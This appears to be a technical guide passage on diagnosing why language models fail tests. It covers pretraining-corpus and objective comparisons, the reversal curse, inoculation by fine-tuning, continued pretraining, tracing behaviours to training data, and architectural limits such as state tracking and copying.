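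PAWS is the clearest example of how little the pretraining corpus can matter. Without pretraining, the model did no better than guessing, but after pretraining on any of the three corpora it scored about 97%. On QQP, pretraining on a 43-megabyte sample of Wikipedia gave 84% of the gain from the full corpus. Most of the improvement came from training on the objective with almost any text, though some of it may come from the extra training steps.

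The large corpus mattered more on other tests. On SQuAD, where the model answers a question from a given passage, it scored 15.8 without pretraining, 63.0 after pretraining on SQuAD's own text and 76.0 after pretraining on books and Wikipedia. On SWAG, where the model picks the most likely next event, the corresponding scores were 27.6, 60.6 and 73.8.

Krishna and colleagues repeated their ELECTRA-small experiments with RoBERTa-base and found that pretraining on the task's own text gave the better result on five of the ten datasets. The two models differ in training objective and in size (14 million weights against 110 million), but both are transformers, although the paper describes this as a check on other "pretraining architectures".

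The study shows that a pretrained model's lead over an untrained one is weak evidence that the model gained knowledge from a huge corpus. This applies to models fine-tuned on plenty of labelled examples. Krishna and colleagues point out that GPT-3's success without fine-tuning clearly suggests that knowledge from the corpus plays a part. The study varied the corpus and held the objective fixed, so it can't show which objective is best.

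### Paired models trained on the same text

Comparing objectives requires pairs of models that match in everything else. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built such pairs, the Ettin suite, at sizes from 17 million to one billion weights. Each pair has an encoder trained to predict masked words and a decoder, a transformer that writes text, trained to predict the next word. Both were trained on up to two trillion tokens of the same public text with the same recipe, so they differed only in objective and attention pattern.

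On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million weights scored 89.2% and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. The decoders did better on average on the tests that researchers usually give to text-writing models, though which model in a pair did better could change from one test to another. At 400 million weights, the encoder scored 35.6% on the hard ARC questions and the decoder 33.6%, while the decoder was far ahead on HellaSwag. The encoders took these tests by filling in blanks at the end of the text, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

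Weller and colleagues also tested the models for gender bias by having them choose a pronoun in sentences about people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than decoders trained on the same text, so no one could have predicted this difference from the corpus alone.

The researchers then trained the finished models further on the other objective, using 50 billion tokens for most model sizes. Decoders retrained to predict masked words stayed about as far behind the encoders on MNLI. They came closer on a search test, scoring 41.4 against the encoder's 42.2 at 400 million weights. A billion-weight encoder retrained to predict next words scored 18.9% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, while the decoder scored 32.0%. On a set of MMLU questions, the retrained encoder scored 37.0% and the decoder 27.0%.

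In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million to one billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. All the models read the same samples in the same order. Masked-word prediction gave better results than next-word prediction on sentence classification and especially on question answering. Next-word prediction did as well or better on labelling individual words, such as names.

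The ranking also depended on the amount of training. Next-word models led on classification and question answering for roughly the first 24 billion tokens, and on search for the first 47 billion. Masked-word models then caught up and often overtook them. An experiment that stopped at 20 billion tokens would have favoured the wrong objective for anyone planning to train on 100 billion. Weller and colleagues suggest that next-word models learn faster from little text because every token contributes to the loss.

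The two studies disagree about switching objectives. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a finished next-word model, given more training on masked words, matched or beat a masked-word model given the same extra training. Weller and colleagues found that a performance gap remained after the switch, and attribute the other result to its small scale. The proportions may matter more than the scale. Both studies used about 50 billion tokens for the longest second stage, but this was a third of all the training in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study and about 2% in Weller and colleagues'. The studies also hid different shares of tokens and used slightly different forms of masked-word prediction. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained models from scratch on a fixed budget, those trained on next words for the first quarter and masked words for the rest beat those trained only on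 masked words.

### The reversal curse

Researchers have blamed the reversal curse on the training objective, the data and the architecture in turn. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that go from B to A. They invented celebrities, such as a composer named Uriah Hawthorne, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. The name always came before the description in 30 facts and after it in another 30. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to teach the model that facts are reversible. They wrote each fact in 30 paraphrases.

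When questions followed the order of the training text, GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of the name-first facts. In the reverse order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, and the model didn't give the correct name a higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more examples and different training settings didn't help. Models could easily reverse "A is B" when the researchers put it in the prompt, so the problem lies in facts stored in the weights.

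The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on.

#### The objective as the cause

Training on "A is B" with next-word prediction rewards the model for predicting B from A, but not for predicting A from B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analyses a simplified transformer in which this training strengthens the link from A to B but doesn't change the link from B to A. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) call the resulting failure to recall A from B inherent in next-word prediction. They report that larger scale, reversed tokens and a simple switch to two-way attention don't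 solve it, while objectives that don't depend on one fixed order of prediction help considerably.

Early evidence for this view did not separate the training objective from other possible causes. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports scores on reversed questions of about 80% for GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, but the two models also differ in architecture and training text. A better test in the same paper fine-tuned Llama with a different objective, which raised its score by about 70 points.

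Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 artificial entities linked by 20 relations. The training data gave nearly all the facts in both directions, but gave 200 test facts only from A to B. When tested on those facts from B to A, models trained on next-word prediction scored close to 0%, and models trained on masked-word prediction scored 100%. When the researchers stopped hiding A during training, so that the model never had to predict it, the masked-word models also fell to 0%.

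Masked-word prediction gives the model direct practice at recovering A from B, but doesn't seem to teach it to infer that a fact can be reversed. The models' internal representations support this, since a fact and its reverse were far apart and looked like two separate entries. On their other datasets, the researchers compared BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, with Gemma-3, which has four billion, so those results mix the effect of the objective with those of size, corpus and design.

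Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, consider the objective an incomplete explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to recover A from a B on its right. In the reverse question, B is on the left, and it isn't obvious why the practice should carry over. In a one-layer transformer, they show that B's contribution to the score of answer A is

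α × Y(A, B)

where Y(A, B) is the stored evidence that B points to A, and α is the attention that the blank pays to B. If position affects only α, the same stored evidence serves both word orders. If the network adds position to each token's representation, the evidence changes with position too.

They tested this by changing the position encoding and nothing else. The models learned letter pairs in one order only, within sequences of ten tokens:

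| Position encoding, masked-word objective | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions added to each token | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE, which rotates the vectors that attention compares | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi, which adjusts attention scores by distance | 99.7% | 99.8% |

A next-word model scored 0.0% in reverse. Jeon and colleagues compare this with the 43.1% for RoPE, but they describe the next-word model as GPT-2-style, and GPT-2 adds learned positions to each token. If their version did too, the fairer comparison is with 11.5%, and the objective would have a much smaller effect than the position encoding. In LLaDA, a large masked-word model, training in one direction also raised the probability of the reversed answer, though it stayed below that of the forward answer.

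#### The order of facts in the text

A next-word model could learn both directions if the text contained both. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With equal computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained normally. The researchers attribute the curse's persistence, even after trillions of tokens, to Zipf's law. A few facts appear very often in text and most appear rarely, so many never appear in both orders.

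In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and the objective the same and changed only the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on invented couples. For a couple named Alice and Bob, the training lines stated that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. No line stated the reversed fact, that the wife of Bob is Alice. When asked for the wife of Bob, the model was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 0% after training on the forward fact alone.

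The second added line may teach more than it seems to, because it makes the model answer a question about a wife with "Alice". Alice then becomes something the model has to predict, as in Coda-Forno and colleagues' successful runs. The method is also fragile. A plainer line, "The name of Alice is Alice", didn't help. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. The main experiments used the weight decay value with the highest reversal accuracy, so the 50% is probably a little high.

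#### The architecture as the cause

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to the way transformers represent entities. A transformer may represent a person one way when reading the name and another way when predicting it, and learning about one person can disturb what the model has stored about others with similar names.

In their first experiment, the researchers replaced each entity's name with its own learned list of numbers. They then trained ordinary next-word transformers on many facts in both directions and others in only one. The models learned to reverse the one-way facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When the researchers gave the entities two-token names that shared tokens with others, the same kind of transformer scored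 0.0%. Transformers trained on next-word prediction can therefore learn to reverse facts, and the way names enter and leave the network seems to be an obstacle.

Wang and Sun then built a network that predicts its own internal representation of the answer instead of the answer's name. The network could reverse facts, and special memory layers that keep entities apart improved it further. They present this as an architectural solution, but they also changed the objective, because the network learned to pick the right representation from a set. Adding memory layers to a standard transformer with the standard objective didn't help. The experiment therefore supports changing the architecture and the objective together, not just the architecture.

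### How to change only the objective

1. Hold the network design fixed, and match everything else as in a comparison of architectures.

2. Change the objective and the attention pattern it needs, and report that both changed. A third model can help separate them. Coda-Forno and colleagues placed a copy of each passage with blanks before the complete passage, and counted the loss only on the complete one. The model kept its left-to-right attention but still had to recover the hidden words. It scored 99.5% on the reversal test with artificial entities, so two-way attention was not necessary there.

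3. Tune each objective separately. Masked-word prediction has an extra setting, the share of hidden tokens. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and none was best for every size and task.

4. Decide what counts as equal training, since masked-word prediction makes fewer predictions from the same text. Match the number of tokens read, report the number of predictions and the computing time, and test at several points during training.

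5. Ignore differences in pretraining loss. A masked-word model has context on both sides of each prediction and a next-word model has it on one, so the two losses measure different tasks. Compare the models on classification and on writing, because a single kind of test may suit one objective. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with six learning rates and five random seeds on each dataset.

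6. Repeat the pretraining as well. Their 38 models were 38 different configurations, so the five seeds measured only the noise in fine-tuning. One of their smaller models did better than a larger one at labelling words, which they put down to chance variation in pretraining.

7. If the question is whether an architecture's lead depends on the objective, train both architectures under both objectives and calculate the interaction in the same way as for two corpora.

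## Testing a finished model with small amounts of new text

Most people who see a model fail a test can't afford to pretrain another model to find out why. They can instead train the finished model a little further on text like the test and see how its scores change. If the developers published the training data, they can also search it for the examples that led to a particular behaviour. Both methods are cheap, but they give weaker evidence about the architecture than a matched comparison does.

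### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a test for models that do well on a standard dataset but badly on a challenge dataset, a set of examples that someone altered to make models fail. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on the standard dataset and measure its score on new items from both datasets. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
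2. Fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples, such as 100.
3. Stop when its score on held-out standard items has not improved for five passes through the examples.
4. Measure both scores again, and repeat with different numbers of examples.

The share of the gap that fine-tuning closes is

(challenge score after − challenge score before) / (standard score before − challenge score before)

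For example, if a model scores 80 on the standard items and 60 on the challenge items, raising its challenge score to 78 closes 90% of the gap.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If the gap closes and the standard score does not fall, the standard training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model. If the standard score falls, the two datasets conflict, for example because the same phrase goes with different answers in each.

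They tried the method on four small networks from 2016 to 2018, before large pretrained transformers became standard. ESIM and a decomposable attention model had learned from MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BiDAF and QANet had learned from SQuAD to answer questions about passages.

| Challenge dataset | Change to the text | Effect of fine-tuning |
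|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples and kept its standard score |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | The same |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words, such as "ordets" | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change, but ESIM's gap was only 2.5% to begin with |
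| Numerical reasoning | New sentence pairs about quantities | ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its standard score fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence added to the end of the passage | BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap with 400 examples, but its standard score fell by 7% |

One hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set. The models that failed on word overlap and negation evidently had the capacity to ignore a meaningless phrase but had not been trained on one. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Liu and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the best challenge score.

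### How a model can pass without the skill

The result for numerical reasoning looks like the quickest success, but Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn arithmetic from so few examples. They found that three rules, applied in order, answer 82% of the 7,596 items correctly, where guessing would give 33%:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer that they contradict each other. This gets all 1,235 such items right.
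2. If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer that it neither follows nor contradicts. This gets 2,532 of 2,664 right.
3. Otherwise, answer that the second sentence follows. This gets 2,466 of 3,697 right.

None of the rules uses the numbers in the sentences. For example, one pair states that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and then that he has less than 750 pounds. The second statement follows from the first, but the second rule gives the wrong answer. A model that had learned such rules would apply them to ordinary sentences too, which may be why the standard scores fell. When using inoculation, it is therefore useful to try writing a few simple rules for the challenge dataset before crediting a model with a skill. BiDAF may also have used a shortcut, since the misleading sentence always came last and the model could learn to ignore the last sentence.

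A dataset in which one answer dominates causes a similar problem, because the model can learn to give that answer every time. In one challenge dataset about antonyms, the answer to every item was "contradiction".

A standard score can also fall because the model forgets. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes how a model trained only on a small dataset soon overfits it and forgets what it knew. One remedy is replay, which mixes earlier training data into the fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay also helped on the new task, as much as having 1.09 to 1.87 times the target data would. Repeating an inoculation with standard examples mixed in is a useful control. If the standard score recovers and the challenge score stays high, the two datasets don't conflict.

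### Why a failure to adapt does not settle the question of architecture

When neither score changes, Liu and colleagues conclude that the challenge has revealed a fundamental weakness of the model. They also attribute such a weakness to the whole model family, which doesn't follow, because fine-tuning only slightly changes one set of weights and the same architecture can have any weights. The failure shows only that this model could not learn the task from its starting weights with this many examples and these settings.

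Spelling errors illustrate the difference. ESIM reads whole words, so it has learned nothing useful about a misspelling such as "ordets". Liu and colleagues also tried a version that reads letters. It did no better, and they concluded that the weakness went beyond how the model represents words. But that version had presumably seen mostly correct spelling in its original training and then at most 1,000 challenge examples. The same network might have done well if its original training text had contained many misspellings. The stopping rule may also have limited its challenge score, because fine-tuning ended when the standard score stopped improving, even if the challenge score was still rising.

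The reversal curse, a model's failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B", is a clearer example of how fine-tuning can mislead. Fine-tuning did not teach GPT-3 to reverse facts, but Coda-Forno and colleagues' left-to-right transformer recalled reversed facts after they changed its training objective. Someone who relied on fine-tuning alone would have wrongly blamed the transformer architecture.

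Success is stronger evidence than failure, because if a model learns the task without a shortcut, its architecture can do the task. But if the model went through both pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, its success doesn't show which of the two lacked the necessary examples.

### Continued pretraining on the target register

Unlike inoculation, continued pretraining needs only plain text from the target register, not examples with answers, because the model is still learning to predict words. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested this on RoBERTa with four collections of between two and eight billion tokens. They trained one copy on each collection for 12,500 steps and then fine-tuned it on two classification tasks from the same field. As a control, they also fine-tuned a copy trained on an unrelated collection. The table gives F1 scores over five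 fine-tuning runs.

| Task | RoBERTa | After matching text | After unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 79.4 ± 1.3 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 86.9 ± 0.1 |
| Purpose of citations in computer science | 63.0 ± 5.8 | 75.4 ± 2.5 | 66.4 ± 4.1 |
| Relations between terms in computer science | 77.3 ± 1.9 | 80.8 ± 1.5 | 79.2 ± 0.9 |
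| Partisan news | 86.6 ± 0.9 | 88.2 ± 5.9 | 76.4 ± 4.9 |
| News topics | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 |
| Helpfulness of product reviews | 65.1 ± 3.4 | 66.5 ± 1.4 | 65.1 ± 2.8 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 95.4 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.4 |

Unrelated text usually lowered the scores, so the gains from matching text did not come simply from more training. In computer science, however, unrelated text also helped a little, so part of the gain there may have nothing to do with the field. The largest gain, 12.4 points, was measured on 139 test items. The partisan news test has only 65 items, so a gain of 1.6 points is about one item.

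Continued pretraining lowered RoBERTa's loss from 1.32 to 0.99 on biomedical papers and from 2.10 to 1.93 on product reviews. On news, which was in RoBERTa's original corpus, loss rose from 1.08 to 1.16. After training on two billion tokens of reviews, the model's loss on them was still about twice its loss on biomedical papers, so most of the loss on reviews probably came from the text itself or from the model's design.

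#### Essays by learners of English

More recent results are less uniform. Nguyen (2026), in *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring*, continued the pretraining of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on 45 million words by learners of English, then trained them to score essays from two English exams, FCE and IELTS. The typical error (root-mean-square error) fell in only two of the six comparisons. For BERT, it fell from 2.316 to 2.101 on FCE (scored from 0 to 20) but rose from 0.632 to 0.737 on IELTS (scored from 0 to 9).

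Nguyen suspected that the corpus and the test essays differed in proficiency level, since the corpus holds mostly beginners' writing. FCE essays were closest in word frequency to the intermediate part of the corpus, and IELTS essays to the advanced part. Nguyen repeated the training with eight million tokens from one range of levels at a time. For BERT, intermediate text gave the lowest error on FCE, 2.064. On IELTS, the most advanced text gave an error of 0.695, which was better than the full corpus but worse than no extra training.

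Nguyen also reports that at least one of three ranges of levels beat the full corpus in 17 of 24 comparisons. That is weak evidence, because if the three ranges and the full corpus had been equally good, one of the ranges would have come first about 18 times by chance. Nguyen used one random seed, and the IELTS test set has only about 107 essays.

The paper concludes that the benefit depends on the encoder's architecture, but the experiment can't show this. BERT and RoBERTa have essentially the same architecture but learned from different corpora, so the differences between them could come from their original pretraining text.

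#### When to stop, and what to predict

The result can also depend on when the researchers stop training. In *Climate-ModernBERT*, Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining ModernBERT on climate text and averaged its F1 scores on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 73.5. Training on a collection of papers, reports and news raised the average to 75.3, and adding web pages and machine-written text to the collection lowered it to 74.0. After a final stage in which the learning rate fell, the average was 74.4 with the smaller collection and 74.6 with the larger one. Scores varied by one to two and a half points between seeds, so it is uncertain which collection is better.

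The best of the 21 versions scored 76.3 and came from training three models separately, one on each kind of text, and averaging their weights. Training one model on all three kinds together gave 74.6. A mixture that doesn't help may therefore still contain useful text that the model didn't learn well in that combination.

A short run can also change a model's style before its knowledge. In another paper titled *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and tested them at 18 points along the way. Another language model scored their written answers against those of the original models. These scores reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, whereas accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion. The difference was not quite statistically significant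 (p = 0.06, from six models), but the answers' factual quality also kept improving after their clarity and helpfulness had levelled off. Someone who stopped after two billion tokens might have wrongly concluded that the training could improve the models' writing but not their medical knowledge.

The training objective also affects how well a model adapts to new text. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports better results on biomedical text when an encoder switched to predicting the next word for a while, then returned to predicting masked words. The architecture stayed the same, so when an encoder adapts badly, changing the objective may be enough.

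### Adding the text earlier

A company with its own collection of specialised text usually takes a finished model and fine-tunes it. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Baek, Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that works on training data, compared this with adding the text during pretraining. They trained two kinds of model with one billion weights:

- One kind read 200 billion tokens of general text and then went through fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of specialised text.
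- The other kind also read 200 billion tokens, but up to 5% of them came from the specialised text, which therefore repeated up to 33 times. It then went through the same fine-tuning.

The early mixture gave a lower loss on new text in all three fields. The researchers also trained a three-billion-weight model on general text and fine-tuned it, to see how much the smaller model could reduce its lead.

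| Specialised text | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the larger model's lead made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music in written notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

According to the paper's summary, the smaller model beat the larger one on fields far from web text, but in the results it did so only on proofs. The reductions in loss were small, though accuracy on mathematics problems rose by up to 6 points. Baek and colleagues argue that a small model pretrained with specialised text becomes cheaper overall than a larger fine-tuned one after processing about a trillion tokens in use.

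The two kinds of model had the same architecture and learned from the same specialised text, but only one kind saw it early. When a finished model adapts poorly to fine-tuning, the cause can therefore be that it saw the text too late. Replay, which mixed 10% or 20% general text into the fine-tuning, slowed overfitting, but the models without early specialised text still did worse.

Early mixing can work poorly when there is little new text. With only 3 or 30 million tokens of music, the gain shrank or turned into a loss in longer training runs because the model read the same text too many times. With 30 million tokens, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. With 3 million, the model overfit even then.

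The gain also depended on what the general corpus already contained. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, early translation examples gave a gain of about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the general corpus, and about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Some failures come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which developers call post-training. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, a set of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. Its developers published all of the post-training data, including about 940,000 example questions with answers. Murray and colleagues traced unwanted answers to these examples with a tool called TURF:

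1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training question and ten of every answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code". The tool then sorts the descriptions of questions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning.
2. For an unwanted answer, a language model picks out the features that make it wrong.
3. The tool finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that are most similar to each of these features.
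4. It counts which groups of question descriptions occur most often with those answers, and looks for the same features in the question that went wrong.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when someone asked a question in elaborate language. The tool linked this to formal vocabulary in coding questions. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

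Habits a model learns from its training data can lower its benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the format of the data-extraction examples in Tülu 3's training data, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% less, often only a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The new format barely affected Qwen2, a comparable model that wasn't trained on those examples. Without this comparison, a tester might have blamed the drop on Tülu 3's reasoning ability.

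#### Removing the examples

A frequent pattern in the training data shows only a correlation with a model's behavior, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models with some examples removed or added. Tülu 3 had denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contained about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that rejected the false premise. Models trained on fewer of these examples rejected fewer true facts, as did models trained on additional examples that gave helpful answers about true inventions. All the retrained models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

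Tülu 3 had a harmless habit of ending solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 training examples. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the phrase from those examples, and the retrained models never used it. The habit therefore came from those examples, not from the pretraining corpus or the architecture.

This method works only when the developers publish their data. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, answered "No" when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct sum, but they could not trace the error to particular examples. The tool searches post-training examples but not the pretraining corpus, so finding no match doesn't rule out a cause there. The ablations left out the later reinforcement learning, which unpredictably strengthened some habits and weakened others.

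### From each result to the next test

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred examples close the gap, the standard score holds, and simple rules fail on the challenge items | The architecture can do the task, and earlier training lacked suitable examples | Test the base model, to see whether pretraining or later training left the gap |
| The gap closes, but simple rules also score well | The model may have learned only the rules | Rewrite the items so that the rules fail |
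| The gap closes, but the standard score falls | The model forgot earlier material, or the datasets conflict | Repeat with standard examples mixed in |
| The gap stays open | This model did not adapt with these examples and settings | Use more examples and other learning rates, then continue pretraining on the target register |
| Continued pretraining helps with matching text but not with unrelated text | A mismatch caused at least part of the failure | Measure how much of the gap remains, and try more of the matching text |
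| Matching and unrelated text help equally | The model needed more training of any kind | Continue on general text for longer |
| Style improves but knowledge does not | The run may have been too short | Test at several later points |
| Neither fine-tuning nor continued pretraining helps | The cause remains open: late or scarce text, the objective, or the architecture | Change the objective, then compare architectures on one corpus |
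| Removing certain training examples removes the behaviour | Those examples caused it | Add balancing examples and check that wanted behaviour survives |

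## Evidence that does point to the architecture

If a failure persists with different text, with a different objective and with more training, the architecture becomes the most likely cause. But "this architecture can't do it" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| No setting of the weights solves the task (a limit of expressivity) | A proof, with its assumptions stated | One network of that design that solves it |
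| A solution exists, but training doesn't find it (a limit of learnability) | Failures across many seeds, settings and amounts of data | One training run that finds it |
| Training finds the solution, but only with more data than another design needs | Learning curves for both designs on the same data | Equal curves after equally careful tuning |

Only a proof can establish a limit of expressivity, and the proofs concern inputs of unlimited length. They rule out a single network of fixed size that handles every length. For any fixed length, a large enough network could store every possible input with its answer. In practice, a limit of expressivity can therefore look like a need for more data. Merrill and colleagues use this idea to explain why their hybrid model learned from fewer tokens than a transformer. They assume that when a network can't express a task, it approximates the task with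 a large lookup table, which takes more weights and more examples.

### Tracking swaps with a fixed number of layers

If a ball starts under the first of five cups, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2. Researchers call this kind of problem state tracking. It also comes up in program code, where a line may exchange the values of two variables.

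Adding numbers is easy for a transformer because their order doesn't matter, so one attention layer can average over all of them. The order of swaps does matter, but the network can save steps by merging neighbouring swaps, which turns 128 swaps into 64 rearrangements, then 32, and a single one after seven rounds. Longer inputs need more rounds, but the number of layers is fixed.

Mathematicians don't yet know whether a cleverer method could track swaps in a fixed number of layers. Researchers have proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can solve, even if their gates can count. Tracking swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought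 Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) says that the two classes are widely conjectured to differ. If they do, no transformer of fixed depth can track swap sequences of every length in one pass.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on three tasks with 60 possible answers each. The hard one gives a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and asks for the result. An easy one amounts to adding minutes on a clock face. The networks were trained on the correct running result at every position, so a lack of feedback can't explain a failure. On the hard task, accuracy collapsed at 16 steps for networks with two layers and at 64 steps for networks with four, while networks with eight layers still scored 88.6% at 64. Networks with two, four and eight layers could track at most about 8, 30 and 110 steps respectively. On the clock task, four-layer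 networks were still right at 128 steps.

In the remaining task, the order of the steps matters, but a shallow solution exists for any length. The four-layer networks still scored only 25% at 128 steps, which is what they would get by computing the part where order doesn't matter and guessing the rest. They had not learned the shallow solution in training, but someone who saw only the scores could not tell this failure from a limit of expressivity.

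### Depth, precision and written steps

The limit on state tracking depends on several assumptions. Adding layers lets a network handle longer inputs before it collapses, as happened with the eight-layer networks, but some inputs will always be too long for a network of fixed depth.

Numerical precision also limits what a transformer can compute. Suppose a model has to decide whether most of 1,001 votes are "yes". The share of yes votes is 0.5005 if there are 501 and 0.4995 if there are 500, and this difference shrinks as the number of votes grows. A network that stores every number with a fixed number of digits eventually can't represent it. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), such a network is limited to AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰ that lacks unlimited counting. If the precision grows with the input, the network can count, but even very high precision does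 not lift a fixed-depth transformer above TC⁰.

The most important assumption is that the model answers in one pass, without writing intermediate steps. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through all its layers, in which it can read what it has already written. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of size T if it writes T intermediate steps. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks that wrote out the running result after every rearrangement scored 100% at every length up to 128. When filler replaced those running results before the final answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would score (1.7%).

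A model that could solve a task by writing out steps won't necessarily do so. He and colleagues also gave the hard task, in words, to Qwen3-32B, an open transformer that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored 62% on four-step problems and 29% on eight-step ones. Without written reasoning it scored at most 3%, but it did equally badly on the clock task, and even a two-layer network has enough layers for four steps. Its failure without written reasoning is therefore no evidence for the limit on depth. More likely, its training had not taught it to solve such problems without writing out the steps.

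### Copying with a memory of fixed size

The limit on recurrent networks is easier to prove and needs no conjecture. A recurrent network reads the text once and keeps only its state. If the state has 8 bits, it can take 256 different values. There are 676 strings of two letters, so many of them must leave the network in the same state, and from then on it can't tell them apart. It can copy at most 256 of the 676 correctly, or 38%. In general, with random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D and a state with S possible values,

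share copied correctly ≤ S / D^L

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved this bound and showed that a transformer with two layers can copy much longer strings. To choose the next token, the transformer finds where the last few tokens appear in the original string and outputs the token that followed them. This method fails only if the same run of tokens occurs twice. The bound doesn't apply to the transformer because its memory grows with the input, which also makes long inputs need more compute.

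The bound matters less for real networks than it may seem, because Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. So they also tested whether networks learn to use the room they have. They trained a transformer and Mamba, a state-space model, each with about 160 million weights, to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. A string of 300 letters takes about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers, yet the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent network. The largest LSTM they managed to train, with 40 million weights, learned to copy shorter strings but never strings of that length. The proof doesn't explain these results, which support the claim that recurrent networks need more data to learn copying, and perhaps that training an LSTM doesn't find the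 solution at all.

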